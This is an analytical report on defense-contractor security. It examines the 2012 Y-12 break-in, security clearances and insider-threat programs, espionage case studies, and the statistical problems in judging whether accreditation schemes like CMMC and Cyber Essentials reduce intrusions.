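Y-12 processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department oversees it, not DCSA, but contractors operated and guarded it, and the government rated their security. A physical break-in is harder to keep secret than a network intrusion, so this is a rare case in which outsiders can compare those ratings with what happened.

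Early on July 28, 2012, three antiwar activists cut through three fences and reached the building that held highly enriched uranium. They were Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice (Oak Ridge Today (2012)). Rice was an 82-year-old nun (Liang (2012), in *Security Snafu*). They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Guards who heard the hammering mistook them for maintenance workers.

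The alarms went off. One officer checked them with a movable camera, which procedures did not allow for this purpose, and missed the three intruders it showed. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first officer to arrive by car was on his cell phone and didn't notice the intruders until they walked up and "surrendered".

A fixed camera that covered the area had also been broken for about six months. The Energy Department required repairs of critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Pantex, a site in Texas, classed such cameras as critical, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, where repairs could wait. A second detection feature was also out of order, and nobody knew for how long, because technicians tested only whether the device was sending a signal. One security officer told the inspector general's staff that if this feature had been working, guards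 would have detected the intruders before they cut the innermost fence.

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and its ratings were excellent. Since at least 2010, reports from the contractors and their federal overseers had indicated that the physical security systems worked as intended. Senior officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that owns Y-12, considered the site one of their better performers.

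The inspector general found that NNSA had based its high ratings of the contractors on quarterly reports from its site office, which had drawn those reports from the contractors' self-assessments. The two apparent levels of government checking therefore largely repeated the contractors' own views.

An independent review in May 2012, two months before the break-in, concluded that the systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The reviewers looked only at the alarm system, and in a narrow sense they were right, because the alarms did sound. The failure came afterwards, when guards who were used to false alarms had to decide whether this one was real.

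Federal and contractor officials already received a daily list of all the broken equipment, but nobody analyzed what the failures meant together, so more data would not have helped much. Federal staff on site said that, under a policy that left contractors to manage themselves, they could not make the contractor speed up repairs as long as it had a substitute measure in place, such as sending a guard to look. One said he had instructions not to evaluate how the contractors did their work.

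The break-in doesn't show that a thief could have taken uranium. The protesters never got inside the building, and they weren't trying to steal anything or escape. But a trained team would probably have found the fences no harder to cross. The most relevant warning for other accreditations is about relying on self-assessment. DCSA's inspectors make their own visits, so their ratings should be more independent than Y-12's were, unless they rely too heavily on the self-inspection report each company must keep for them.

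### The test in the patrol car

The Energy Department sent its own inspectors to Y-12 a month after the break-in. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one of them was riding in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle when he found a copy, with answers, of the written test that a sample of the guards were due to take the next day.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the draft test leaked. The inspectors had sent it to B&W, the company that ran the site, to check the questions for accuracy. B&W passed it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, which supplied the guards. Within a day or so, an officer there described it at a daily meeting as a set of revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed it to shift captains, who sent it on.

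WSI-Oak Ridge staff all denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but found their testimony questionable. The document was clearly marked as a test, and the officer's email had warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. The company's official response later included a version of the email without that warning. The officer said he had considered altering the message, decided against it and then printed the wrong copy by mistake. The company fired him. The inspector general couldn't establish whether there had been a cover-up.

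The inspectors rewrote the test, so the leak did not affect the result. But they had sent it to the contractor because federal security officials at Y-12 and many other sites didn't know enough about guard operations to check the questions themselves. The B&W official who forwarded the test said he had handled such materials the same way at another high-security site. NNSA disputed that its oversight policy was to blame and attributed the leak to a contractor's abuse of trust.

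Oak Ridge had had a similar problem before. In January 2004 the inspector general reported that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before they were tested on them. The inspector general had also received information about improprieties in performance tests there going back to the mid-1980s. Good scores from those years are weak evidence of how the guards would have handled a surprise attack.

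## How much protection do security clearances give against insiders?

A foreign spy can't use a stolen password to get onto a network that isn't connected to the internet, but a contractor's own staff already use it. The government's main safeguard against disloyal staff is the personal security clearance, a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. A company's facility clearance doesn't extend to its employees, so each one who handles secrets needs their own clearance.

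### What vetting examines

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor must first determine that an employee's access is essential to a classified contract, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. The employee fills in a long questionnaire and submits fingerprints, and investigators check records and conduct interviews where necessary. One tier of investigation covers confidential and secret information, and another covers top secret and compartmented information. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

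Government officials called adjudicators then review the results. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* lists 13 subjects they consider, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. They resolve any doubt in favor of national security. According to DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), they weigh both favorable and unfavorable facts to decide whether the person is an acceptable risk.

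Even after a favorable decision, an employee can see classified information only if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness and have a need to know that particular information.

Adjudicators can't observe loyalty. A 1995 executive order names ten qualities that a cleared person should have, including US citizenship, honesty, discretion and loyalty to the United States. ODNI (2016) released a review of the guidelines then in use, and the reviewers pointed out that officials can verify only citizenship directly and have to infer the other nine qualities from conduct. The reviewers also thought it unreasonable to expect adjudicators to admit only people who would never betray the trust placed in them.

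An investigation also describes a person's past, and years could pass before the next one. Continuous vetting fills the interval with automated checks of records such as arrests and debts, so officials can learn of a problem soon after it enters a database. But many important changes never enter a database. A grudge against an employer or a love affair, for example, usually leaves no record.

The government therefore relies on people to report themselves and each other. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires cleared staff to report certain activities of their own, and behavior by others that could compromise classified information. Companies must report adverse information about their cleared employees, though not rumors, according to eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. Courts have protected companies from defamation claims over these reports, which removes one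 reason not to report.

### The insider-threat program

Federal agencies had to monitor their staff's activity on classified networks from 2012, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). Contractors received similar duties in May 2016, and DCSA's *Insider Threat* traces that change to the September 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. The insider threat program is therefore meant to catch violent employees as well as spies.

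The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016), from the agency that became DCSA, explains what a cleared contractor needs:

- a senior official, who must be a cleared US citizen on the company's staff, to run the program
- a written plan for combining information from departments such as personnel, security, IT and legal
- a way to spot patterns of carelessness with classified information
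- training for all cleared employees before they get access and every year afterwards
- monitoring of users on classified computer systems

Combining information is probably the most useful of these, because facts that mean little separately can matter together. A supervisor may know that an engineer is furious about his retirement terms, while the IT staff know that he has started copying old project files.

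The program has some structural weaknesses. Its monitoring requirement applies only to classified systems, so a company can comply without monitoring the office network where it keeps its trade secrets. Companies themselves certify to the government that their plans are in place. DCSA has checked the minimum requirements during its security reviews since December 2016, but an inspector can confirm that a company has a program far more easily than judge whether it would detect a spy.

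Insider threat programs also offer less protection against a company's senior manager, who appoints the program's head under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*. A program head who suspected the senior manager would have to investigate their own boss, and if one person holds both roles, nobody in the company is left to investigate.

### Four contractor cases

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security. Three of the cases below come from her report.

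In 1985 Randy Jeffries worked without a clearance as a messenger for the Acme Reporting Company in Washington. The company transcribed testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees, some of it secret or top secret. Jeffries had lost an earlier job as an FBI clerk, in which he held a clearance, and had spent several years in drug rehabilitation. Acme still let him destroy classified papers by tearing them into quarters and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. About two months after he started, he took a stack home and contacted the Soviet Military Office.

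The FBI noticed Jeffries's visits there and had agents pose as Soviet officials. He told them he had already handed over more than 40 pages. Investigators found that Acme, an accredited facility, had lied to government auditors about its procedures. The auditors changed their methods afterwards.

Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, had a clearance. He took early retirement in 1989 and resented the terms. Knowing that he would lose his access, he set aside classified documents about the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programs and took them with him. He later offered them to undercover FBI agents on five occasions for $100,000, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison in 1996. Ending his access when he left could not secure the documents he already had at home.

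Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii and had a top secret clearance with access to compartmented information. In June 2011, when he was 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference, and they became lovers. He took classified documents home to help answer her questions. He emailed her some classified information and told her more in conversation, including details of nuclear war plans and missile defenses.

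Bishop's clearance required him to report his contacts with foreigners. He reported the woman but changed her name to a masculine form. His report appeared to comply, and police-style record checks would have found nothing. The FBI arrested him in March 2013, 21 months after he met her, and he received 87 months in prison.

The most recent case is Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into phones, computers and other devices. According to Lawfare, Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, so an allied government had presumably vetted him.

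Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and certain allies. He sold them to a Russian broker, which *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) identified as Operation Zero. He signed contracts that promised further payments for continued support, and he sent the components through encrypted channels.

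Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. The department did not explain in its announcement how investigators caught him or what controls he evaded.

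Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, not with mishandling classified information. If Trenchant kept the components on an unclassified system, the government's monitoring requirement didn't cover them.

### What the record of American spies shows

Herbig grouped her 209 cases by the year each person began. The percentages for clearances below are calculated from her counts.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
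|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Worked for a government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Were 40 or older when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Caught before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Received no money, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

The contractors' share nearly doubled, but their number rose only from eight to 14. Herbig suggests that the increase reflects the government's hiring of contractors after the September 11 attacks, which gave contractors a larger share of the clearances. If so, the figures don't show that contractors are less loyal than civil servants. The period after 1990 also includes more people convicted of offenses other than traditional spying. Seven disclosures from that period went to other Americans, usually journalists. Among the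 best known was that of Edward Snowden, who gave National Security Agency documents to reporters in 2013 while working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

The share of spies who began without a clearance grew from 18 percent in the first period to 43 percent in the last. That doesn't show that clearances prevent spying, because many of these people still depended on someone's access to secrets. Of the 62 who began without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs. Sixteen passed on unclassified information.

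Money was the most common motive in every period, but its share of the motives Herbig recorded fell from 45 percent in the 1980s to 28 percent after 1990. Loyalty to another country or cause made up another 22 percent, and disgruntlement and a wish to please someone accounted for about 15 percent each. These changes matter for continuous vetting because financial checks can't detect proceeds when a spy isn't paid.

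Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig called heartening for counterespionage, may be an illusion. Investigators have had decades to find people who began spying in the 1960s, but someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in her data. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested him. Others who started when he did may never have been caught, and Herbig acknowledged that her data include only cases that became public.

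Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each period. Authorities often conceal how they caught a spy, so this figure is less reliable than the others. But it suggests that colleagues, relatives and the FBI's watch on foreign embassies have mattered at least as much as scheduled background checks.

### Does a clearance make betrayal less likely?

Suppose 2,000 people at a company have sensitive access, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Over ten years it is about 86 percent. If better vetting halved each person's chance, the ten-year risk would still be about 63 percent. If the company kept the original vetting but cut the number of people with access to 200, the ten-year risk would be about 18 percent.

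The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the real one could be far lower. In Herbig's data, 37 people with clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, about 1.4 a year. If two million people held clearances in an average year, that would be one known new spy a year for every 1.4 million of them, and the company's annual risk would be about 0.14 percent. But the known cases leave out undetected spies and most thefts of company secrets by employees. A foreign service would also concentrate on the 2,000 people with the most valuable access. Any precise estimate for a particular company is therefore a guess.

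Nobody has measured how much of the low rate of betrayal among cleared people is due to vetting. A fair test would give cleared and uncleared people the same secrets and compare how often each group betrayed them, which no government will do. Rejected applicants never get the chance to betray anything, so nobody can count the betrayals that screening prevents.

The clearance process has protected secrets in some cases and failed to in others. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to the Soviets and East Germans in 1985 but had none to sell, because officials were still processing his clearance. Agents caught him in a sting before it came through. The vetting didn't expose him, but the wait for access protected the secrets. Myers and Ana Montes, however, had already changed sides when they joined the agencies they betrayed. Cuban intelligence recruited Myers before he had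 a clearance and told him to look for a job that would give him one. Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, where her instructors had her practice for polygraph tests, and then became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba.

Later checks can catch what the initial investigation missed or couldn't have found. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 after an expensive divorce. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, so investigators looked into his travel and finances, and they arrested him 13 months later. By then he had given the Russians the names of all the CIA trainees he had worked with.

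Vetting may also deter insiders. Of the 66 people in Herbig's latest group whose sentences are known, only three avoided prison. But the threat of prison deters only people who think they will be caught, and 59 percent of the group had volunteered rather than been recruited.

A clearance is more certain to help establish responsibility. Someone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can hardly claim not to have known the rules, and a false report like Bishop's is evidence of intent. The government is responsible for deciding who is eligible, and the company for deciding who has a need to know. An employer can be too easily reassured by the government's decision, but its own decision about who sees what has more effect on the odds in the example above.

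Clearances probably reduce the number of betrayals, because they exclude applicants with obvious debts, crimes or conflicting loyalties. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Why most alarms are false

An insider-threat program has to find a few traitors among many loyal employees. Suppose a company has 100,000 staff, 10 of them traitors, and a monitor that flags 90 percent of traitors and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The monitor would flag nine traitors and miss one. It would also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

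The monitor is still useful because someone it flags is about 90 times as likely to be a traitor as the average employee. At ten hours a case, five full-time reviewers could look at everyone on the list in a year. A second test of the same accuracy, with errors independent of the first test's, would leave about eight traitors and ten innocent people on the list. Real tests are seldom independent, though, and an engineer who legitimately works at night and moves large files may fail both.

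The difficulty is greater at a smaller company. With the same monitor, the contractor with 2,000 people would flag about 20 innocent employees, and in roughly four years out of five there would be no new traitor. Reviewers who never see a real case tend to stop expecting one, just as the guards at Y-12 no longer expected a real intruder when the alarms sounded. Employees who learn that a false alarm can damage their careers may also become less willing to report their own troubles or a colleague's. All this assumes that the monitor detects 90 percent of traitors, which no company can verify without knowing who its traitors are.

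### Limiting what one person can take

Some measures work even if vetting and monitoring have both failed. Federal law requires the Defense Department to use several of them on its own systems, according to PolicyRisk's *§2225 Insider Threat Detection*, a summary of the statute. These include disabling ports for removable drives, restricting access by job, auditing unusual activity and blocking unauthorized data transfers. The table shows how these and some simpler measures might have affected the contractor cases.

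| Measure | Where it could have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Give access only to people who need it | Jeffries, who had no clearance | Williams, if his job required access to every product |
| Block removable drives and unusual transfers | Williams, if he copied the components from a company computer | Charlton's documents, if they were on paper |
| Require a second person to approve copying | Williams, if a general manager couldn't overrule the second person | Bishop's conversations |
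| Account for documents when someone leaves | Charlton | Bishop and Williams, who stole while employed |

The second approver would have to be independent of the person making the request, which is hard to arrange when that person is a general manager. CMMC Level 3 omits both NIST's requirement for two-person approval and its enhanced screening of staff.

None of these measures can erase what people know. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote documents from memory for a man he believed was a Russian agent, and they would have helped Russia track American submarines. Memory accounted for 14 percent of the media that Herbig recorded after 1990, compared with 28 percent for electronic files. Technical controls on copying offer much more protection for a full set of aircraft drawings or an AI model's weights, which are too large to memorize, than for the main points of a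 war plan, which a person can remember.

Speed matters too. Williams took eight components over three years, and a control that exposed the first theft could have saved the other seven.

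## Do accredited contractors suffer fewer successful intrusions?

No published study appears to have measured how much accreditation reduces intrusions at defense contractors. A direct test would compare the rate of successful intrusions by state hackers at accredited companies with the rate at similar companies without the accreditation.

GAO has audited CMMC twice, and neither its 2021 report nor its 2026 report compares how often accredited and unaccredited contractors suffer successful intrusions. A general web search and a search of academic preprints found no such comparison either. Neither search covered publications by the Defense Department's inspector general or RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the military, so one could exist there. The government could also have a classified one.

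### What GAO asked the Department to measure

In December 2021 GAO reported that the Department had no measures of CMMC's outcomes, such as whether the program reduced the risk to sensitive information. Counting certified companies would not show whether fewer companies lost weapon drawings. The Department had also not defined when or how it would analyze data from its planned pilot. It had meant to try CMMC on up to 15 purchases in fiscal 2021 but had not yet included it in any.

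The Department agreed to develop the measures. In March 2023 its CMMC office drew up metrics for tracking the rollout's adoption, quality, capacity and cost. It also planned to match anonymized assessment results to the NIST standards behind CMMC, to help judge how effective specific standards are. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendations as implemented.

GAO's summary of the plan doesn't mention intrusions. Assessment results could show, for example, that the share of companies failing the vulnerability-scanning requirement fell from 40 percent one year to 20 percent the next, but finding out whether companies that scan have fewer drawings stolen would also require records of thefts. Anonymous results are hard to match with those records later unless somebody keeps a key to the companies' names.

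### Twenty intrusions, two known to the command

Records of thefts exist, but in 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found them scattered and incomplete. The command moves the military's troops and supplies, mostly with the help of private companies, and airlines provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity. The inquiry examined how much the command knew about hackers in those companies' networks.

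The committee identified about 50 "successful intrusions or other cyber events" aimed at the command's contractors in the year beginning June 2012, including events that nobody had confirmed as break-ins. At least 20 were successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats, all of which investigators attributed to China. The command knew of two of those 20, although the report's introduction gives the number as one.

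The command had included a reporting clause in its contracts since 2010. The clause covered more than 80 companies, and by August 2013 the command had received two reports. To find out why, the committee questioned 11 contractors. Eight said they knew of no intrusions. The other three listed 32, including 11 by advanced persistent threats. The command had heard about one of those 11.

Much of the trouble came from the clause, which none of the contractors who discussed it with the committee understood the way the command did. The clause applied only to networks that held the Department's data at the time of the break-in, and contractors didn't always know which networks those were.

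Other parts of the government knew much more. The FBI had identified 15 intrusions and other events involving advanced persistent threats. Defense agencies needed the FBI's permission to pass this information on, but none asked. The Defense Security Service knew of eight intrusions at companies on the FBI's list, but its records weren't good enough to show whether they were the same ones.

Congress and the Department have tightened the rules since then. Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* described a provision directing the Department to designate "operationally critical contractors" and strengthen their duty to report break-ins by governments. The 72-hour reporting rule now also covers contractors that handle CUI, so under-reporting may be less severe than it was in 2013.

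Ranking those 11 contractors by fewest reported intrusions would put the eight that reported none first. The committee cautioned that these eight might have had intrusions without knowing it. The three that reported 32 may have been better at detecting them.

### How the safer group can look worse

An example with invented figures shows how far this can distort a comparison. Take 500 certified companies and 500 uncertified ones.

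| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that intruders get into | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
| Share of those companies that detect and report it | 80% | 20% |
| Companies that report an intrusion | 40 (8%) | 30 (6%) |

In this example, certification cuts the actual risk of intrusion by two-thirds, but certified companies report a third more intrusions than uncertified ones. A newspaper that saw only the reports would conclude that certification had failed.

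The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of intrusions that companies detect and report. Uncertified companies are three times as likely to lose data in this example, so certified companies will report the higher rate if they detect and report more than three times as large a share of their intrusions. If that share were 40 percent instead of 80, certified companies would report a rate of 4 percent, against 6 percent for uncertified ones. Certified companies would then correctly appear safer, but certification would seem to cut the risk by a third instead of two-thirds.

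Companies that meet the 110 requirements probably notice more of what happens on their networks, because the requirements include logging and monitoring. Preparing for an assessment can also uncover an intruder who has been there for years, and that intrusion could then appear in the statistics as the failure of a newly certified company.

The bias could also run in the other direction. The Department's purchasing rule *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (DFARS) directs contracting officers to consider reported incidents in an overall assessment of the contractor's compliance. A certified company may feel it has more to lose from reporting an incident and interpret its duty to report narrowly. Certified companies would then look safer than they are.

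Attackers' choice of targets would distort a comparison of certified and uncertified companies even if every intrusion were counted. Suppose a foreign service targets half of all certified companies, because they do the most sensitive work, and gets into 20 percent of those it targets. It targets only 5 percent of uncertified companies and gets into 60 percent of those. It therefore breaches 10 percent of all certified companies and 3 percent of all uncertified ones. Certified companies stop 80 percent of the campaigns against them, twice the share that uncertified companies stop, but are still breached more than three times as often.

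This problem is worst for facility clearances, because no uncleared company holds the same secrets and attracts the same attention.

CMMC also has very little history, because the Department suspended its next phase only eight months after the requirement entered contracts. Intruders stayed in the unnamed defense company's network for about a year, so someone who broke into a certified firm in spring 2026 could still be there undetected.

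### The closest studies, from Britain

The United Kingdom's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in 2014, is narrower and has a longer record. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malware, and security updates. At the basic level, an organization assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

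The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the research firm Pye Tait to evaluate Cyber Essentials. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) draws on a survey of 606 organizations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. The evaluators relied mainly on what organizations believed about their own security. They decided against counting successful attacks because attacks may be infrequent and organizations may not disclose them.

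Of the certified organizations, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them from common threats. But organizations without a certificate rated their understanding and confidence about as highly, which the evaluators thought was probably overconfidence. Certified organizations rated their worry about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Sixty-four percent of certified organizations agreed that certification made them better able to identify a common, unsophisticated attack. If they are right, a count of reported attacks would have had the same detection problem as the example above.

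The two groups may also have differed in ways the evaluators couldn't measure. Certification bodies passed the survey link to their clients, so the certified sample was not random. Only 6 percent of the uncertified organizations contacted by phone took part. The evaluators could not match similar organizations across the two groups and warned that this might bias the comparison.

DSIT also cites earlier technical work by Such and colleagues, who studied software flaws instead of organizations' opinions. In 2015 they analyzed 200 vulnerabilities exploitable over the internet and found that the five controls mitigated 99 percent of them. In 2019 they examined 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully mitigated 69 percent of these and partly mitigated another 29 percent. This is good evidence that the controls close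 common openings when a firm applies them, but it doesn't show how often certified firms apply them or what attackers try next.

### A 92 percent drop in insurance claims

The figure British officials quote most is that organizations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without one. Anne W, who works on industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency, gave the figure in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* and attributed it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as the minister for cyber security, Clark presented it as proof that the scheme works. The UK government repeated the claim in a 2026 press release.

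Neither Clark nor Anne W said whether anyone had adjusted for the size or type of organization, so the reduction may partly reflect differences between the two groups. They also didn't give the number of policies or claims, and with small numbers the percentage would be unstable. If an uncertified group made 25 claims and a certified group of the same size made two, the reduction would be 92 percent. Three more claims from the certified group would lower it to 80 percent, which is also the figure DSIT cites from 2022 claims data.

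Selection is a second problem. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organizations held the certificate in early 2024. Organizations that already took security seriously are probably overrepresented in such a small group. DSIT's evaluation supports this, since certified organizations thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway.

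The insurer could make its data much more useful by reporting claims separately for organizations with the basic certificate and those with Cyber Essentials Plus. The controls are the same at both levels, so a difference in claims would give some idea of what independent testing adds. The Pentagon needs to know this while most of its contractors assess themselves.

### Compliance and breaches at other companies

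American corporate law allows a rough comparison between a company's own assurances and a more formal review. Under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, senior executives certify their company's controls in its financial reports. Section 404 requires a formal assessment of those controls, which an outside auditor must also examine at larger companies.

*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared Sarbanes-Oxley findings with publicly reported breaches. In its model, effective controls under Section 302 were associated with 2.88 percent fewer breaches, and a negative finding under Section 404 was associated with about 8.5 percent more. The Section 404 findings were about three times as informative.

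This is modest support for outside checks. Companies that would otherwise have 100 breaches in total would have 108 or 109 if their Section 404 findings were negative, a difference that would be hard to notice in practice. The audits also concern controls over financial reporting, so they cover only part of the security needed to keep spies out.

Westland also found that Section 404 findings were adverse in every credit card breach in the data. Because this result starts from companies that had breaches, it does not show how likely a breach is at a company with adverse findings. If 10 companies had such breaches and 500 had adverse findings, 98 percent of the companies with adverse findings would have had no credit card breach. It also matters whether the adverse finding came before the breach, because auditors have reason to mark down a company's controls after learning of one.

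Several researchers have found that companies with more security have more incidents. Gandal, Moore and colleagues explain in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest in security after a breach. In the working-paper version, they wrote that they knew of no econometric evidence that investing in defenses makes an incident less likely.

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organizations repeatedly, found the same order of events. Organizations that had suffered an incident with a tangible effect were more likely to have improved on all five Cyber Essentials controls by their next interview, while those that had suffered only minor incidents showed no clear change. A single survey taken after the improvements would find good controls and past breaches in the same organizations.

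Firms can add precautions because they have just been hacked, which makes it hard to tell whether precautions prevent incidents. Gandal and colleagues tried to get around this with government survey data on Israeli firms. They used answers about a cybersecurity directive as an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushes firms to add precautions but doesn't otherwise affect whether they have an incident.

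The effect of spending may also depend on the company. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024), a paper on breach disclosure laws, summarizes research in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalized organizations but increased them at highly digitalized ones. The increase could be real, since complex systems are harder to protect, or it could again reflect better detection.

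Vendors' studies tend to be more favorable. Bitsight's *The Impact of Cyber Security Management Practices* (2023) reports a strong relationship between good security practices and a lower probability of a reported incident, with larger companies at higher risk. Bitsight sells security ratings, so it benefits from this result, and the study covers only reported incidents.

### From criminals to state services

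Most of this evidence probably concerns crime rather than espionage. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves to demand payment, so the victim knows when the attack happened and has a loss to claim for. A state intelligence service that copies drawings without leaving a trace causes no insurance claim. A certificate could therefore cut claims by 92 percent without affecting espionage at all.

Certification can also divert criminals to other companies. If a gang can attack only 100 companies a year and picks the weakest, certification can protect the companies that have it while the gang attacks 100 others. A comparison of certified and uncertified companies would then show a large benefit, even though the total number of victims hadn't changed. A state service that wants one aircraft's drawings can switch only to another company that has them, such as a subcontractor. Certifying the main contractor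 could then push the theft down the supply chain, where a company-by-company count would attribute the breach to the subcontractor.

DSIT says Cyber Essentials doesn't address more advanced, targeted attacks. CMMC Level 2 requires much more than the five Cyber Essentials controls, so its effect on state hackers could be larger, but the British figures can't show that.

One piece of evidence points the other way. Anne W wrote that the scheme grew out of investigations by the British government's technical security arm into attacks on several large organizations. The investigators judged that each attacker was capable but didn't use cutting-edge techniques. They concluded that in each case at least one of the five controls would have stopped the attack from progressing.

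Basic controls can therefore stop the first attacks that capable hackers try, but the investigators could not observe what those hackers would have tried next.

### A study that would answer the question

The government already holds most of the data needed for a proper comparison:

- Assessment scores. Under DFARS's *204.7302 Policy* (2026), contractors that must meet NIST SP 800-171 need an assessment no more than three years old at the time of award. The Department also stores the results of Level 2 and Level 3 assessments.
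- Incident reports that contractors file with the Department.
- Intrusions that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies discover for themselves, for example by watching the hackers' servers.
- Technical tests. The NSA offers contractors free services, and GAO reports that as of August 2025 more than 1,300 participants had the NSA scan their internet-facing systems and more than 500 used its automated penetration tests.

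Researchers would count thefts of CUI by state services, whether the company or an agency noticed them. With capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two overlapping counts, they could estimate how many thefts the companies missed. The table applies this method to the 500 certified and 500 uncertified companies, assuming that intelligence agencies see 40 percent of the intrusions in each group.

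| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that companies reported | 40 | 30 |
| Intrusions that agencies saw | 20 | 60 |
| Intrusions on both lists | 16 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 40 × 20 ÷ 16 = 50 | 30 × 60 ÷ 12 = 150 |

Certified companies reported 16 of the 20 intrusions that the agencies saw, or 80 percent. Their 40 reports should be about 80 percent of their true total, or 50 intrusions. The same calculation gives 150 for uncertified companies, so the method recovers the real difference, even though certified companies reported more intrusions.

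The method requires the two lists to be independent. They aren't when the FBI warns a company and the company then files a report, so researchers would have to count only the reports filed before any warning. The estimate would also miss intruders careful enough to evade both the company and the agencies, and these may be the most capable. The automated tests could help because they measure how easily someone can get in, whether or not anyone has.

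Analysts would also need certified and uncertified companies that are otherwise alike. A contract that requires a certificate pushes a company to improve its security, as the directive in the Israeli study did, but it is not a valid instrument because the same contract often gives the company the drawings that attract a foreign intelligence service.

Assigning the order of assessments by lottery would work better. If the Department resumes outside assessments, some companies will have to wait anyway because assessors won't be able to reach everyone at once. The Department could group contractors that do similar work and draw lots for the order within each group. Researchers would then compare the companies assessed in the first year with those still waiting. The few suppliers with the most critical data could go first, outside the lottery. To detect thefts that move down the supply chain,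 the Department could draw lots for whole supply chains and count every loss of a program's data, whichever company it came from.

The July 2026 suspension allows a cheaper but weaker alternative. Researchers could compare companies whose outside assessments were scheduled for shortly before the announcement with those scheduled for shortly after. They should group companies by scheduled date, even if some in the later group went ahead with the assessment, because those companies are probably more committed. They would also have to date each intrusion from when it began, so that an old one found during preparation didn't count against the certificate.

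The study would need many companies if intrusions are rare. The table below gives the approximate number needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect with a standard statistical test at the 5 percent level.

| Companies that lose data in a year without certification | With certification | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
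| 25% | 12.5% | 150 |

State-linked hackers broke into the Transportation Command's contractors at least 20 times in a year. The command's reporting clause covered more than 80 companies, so there was roughly one intrusion for every four companies, though some companies had more than one. If other high-value contractors attract similar attention, a study of a few hundred of them could be enough to test whether accredited firms suffer fewer intrusions. A study of all 200,000 companies in the industrial base would mostly collect data on firms that no foreign service had tried to break into.

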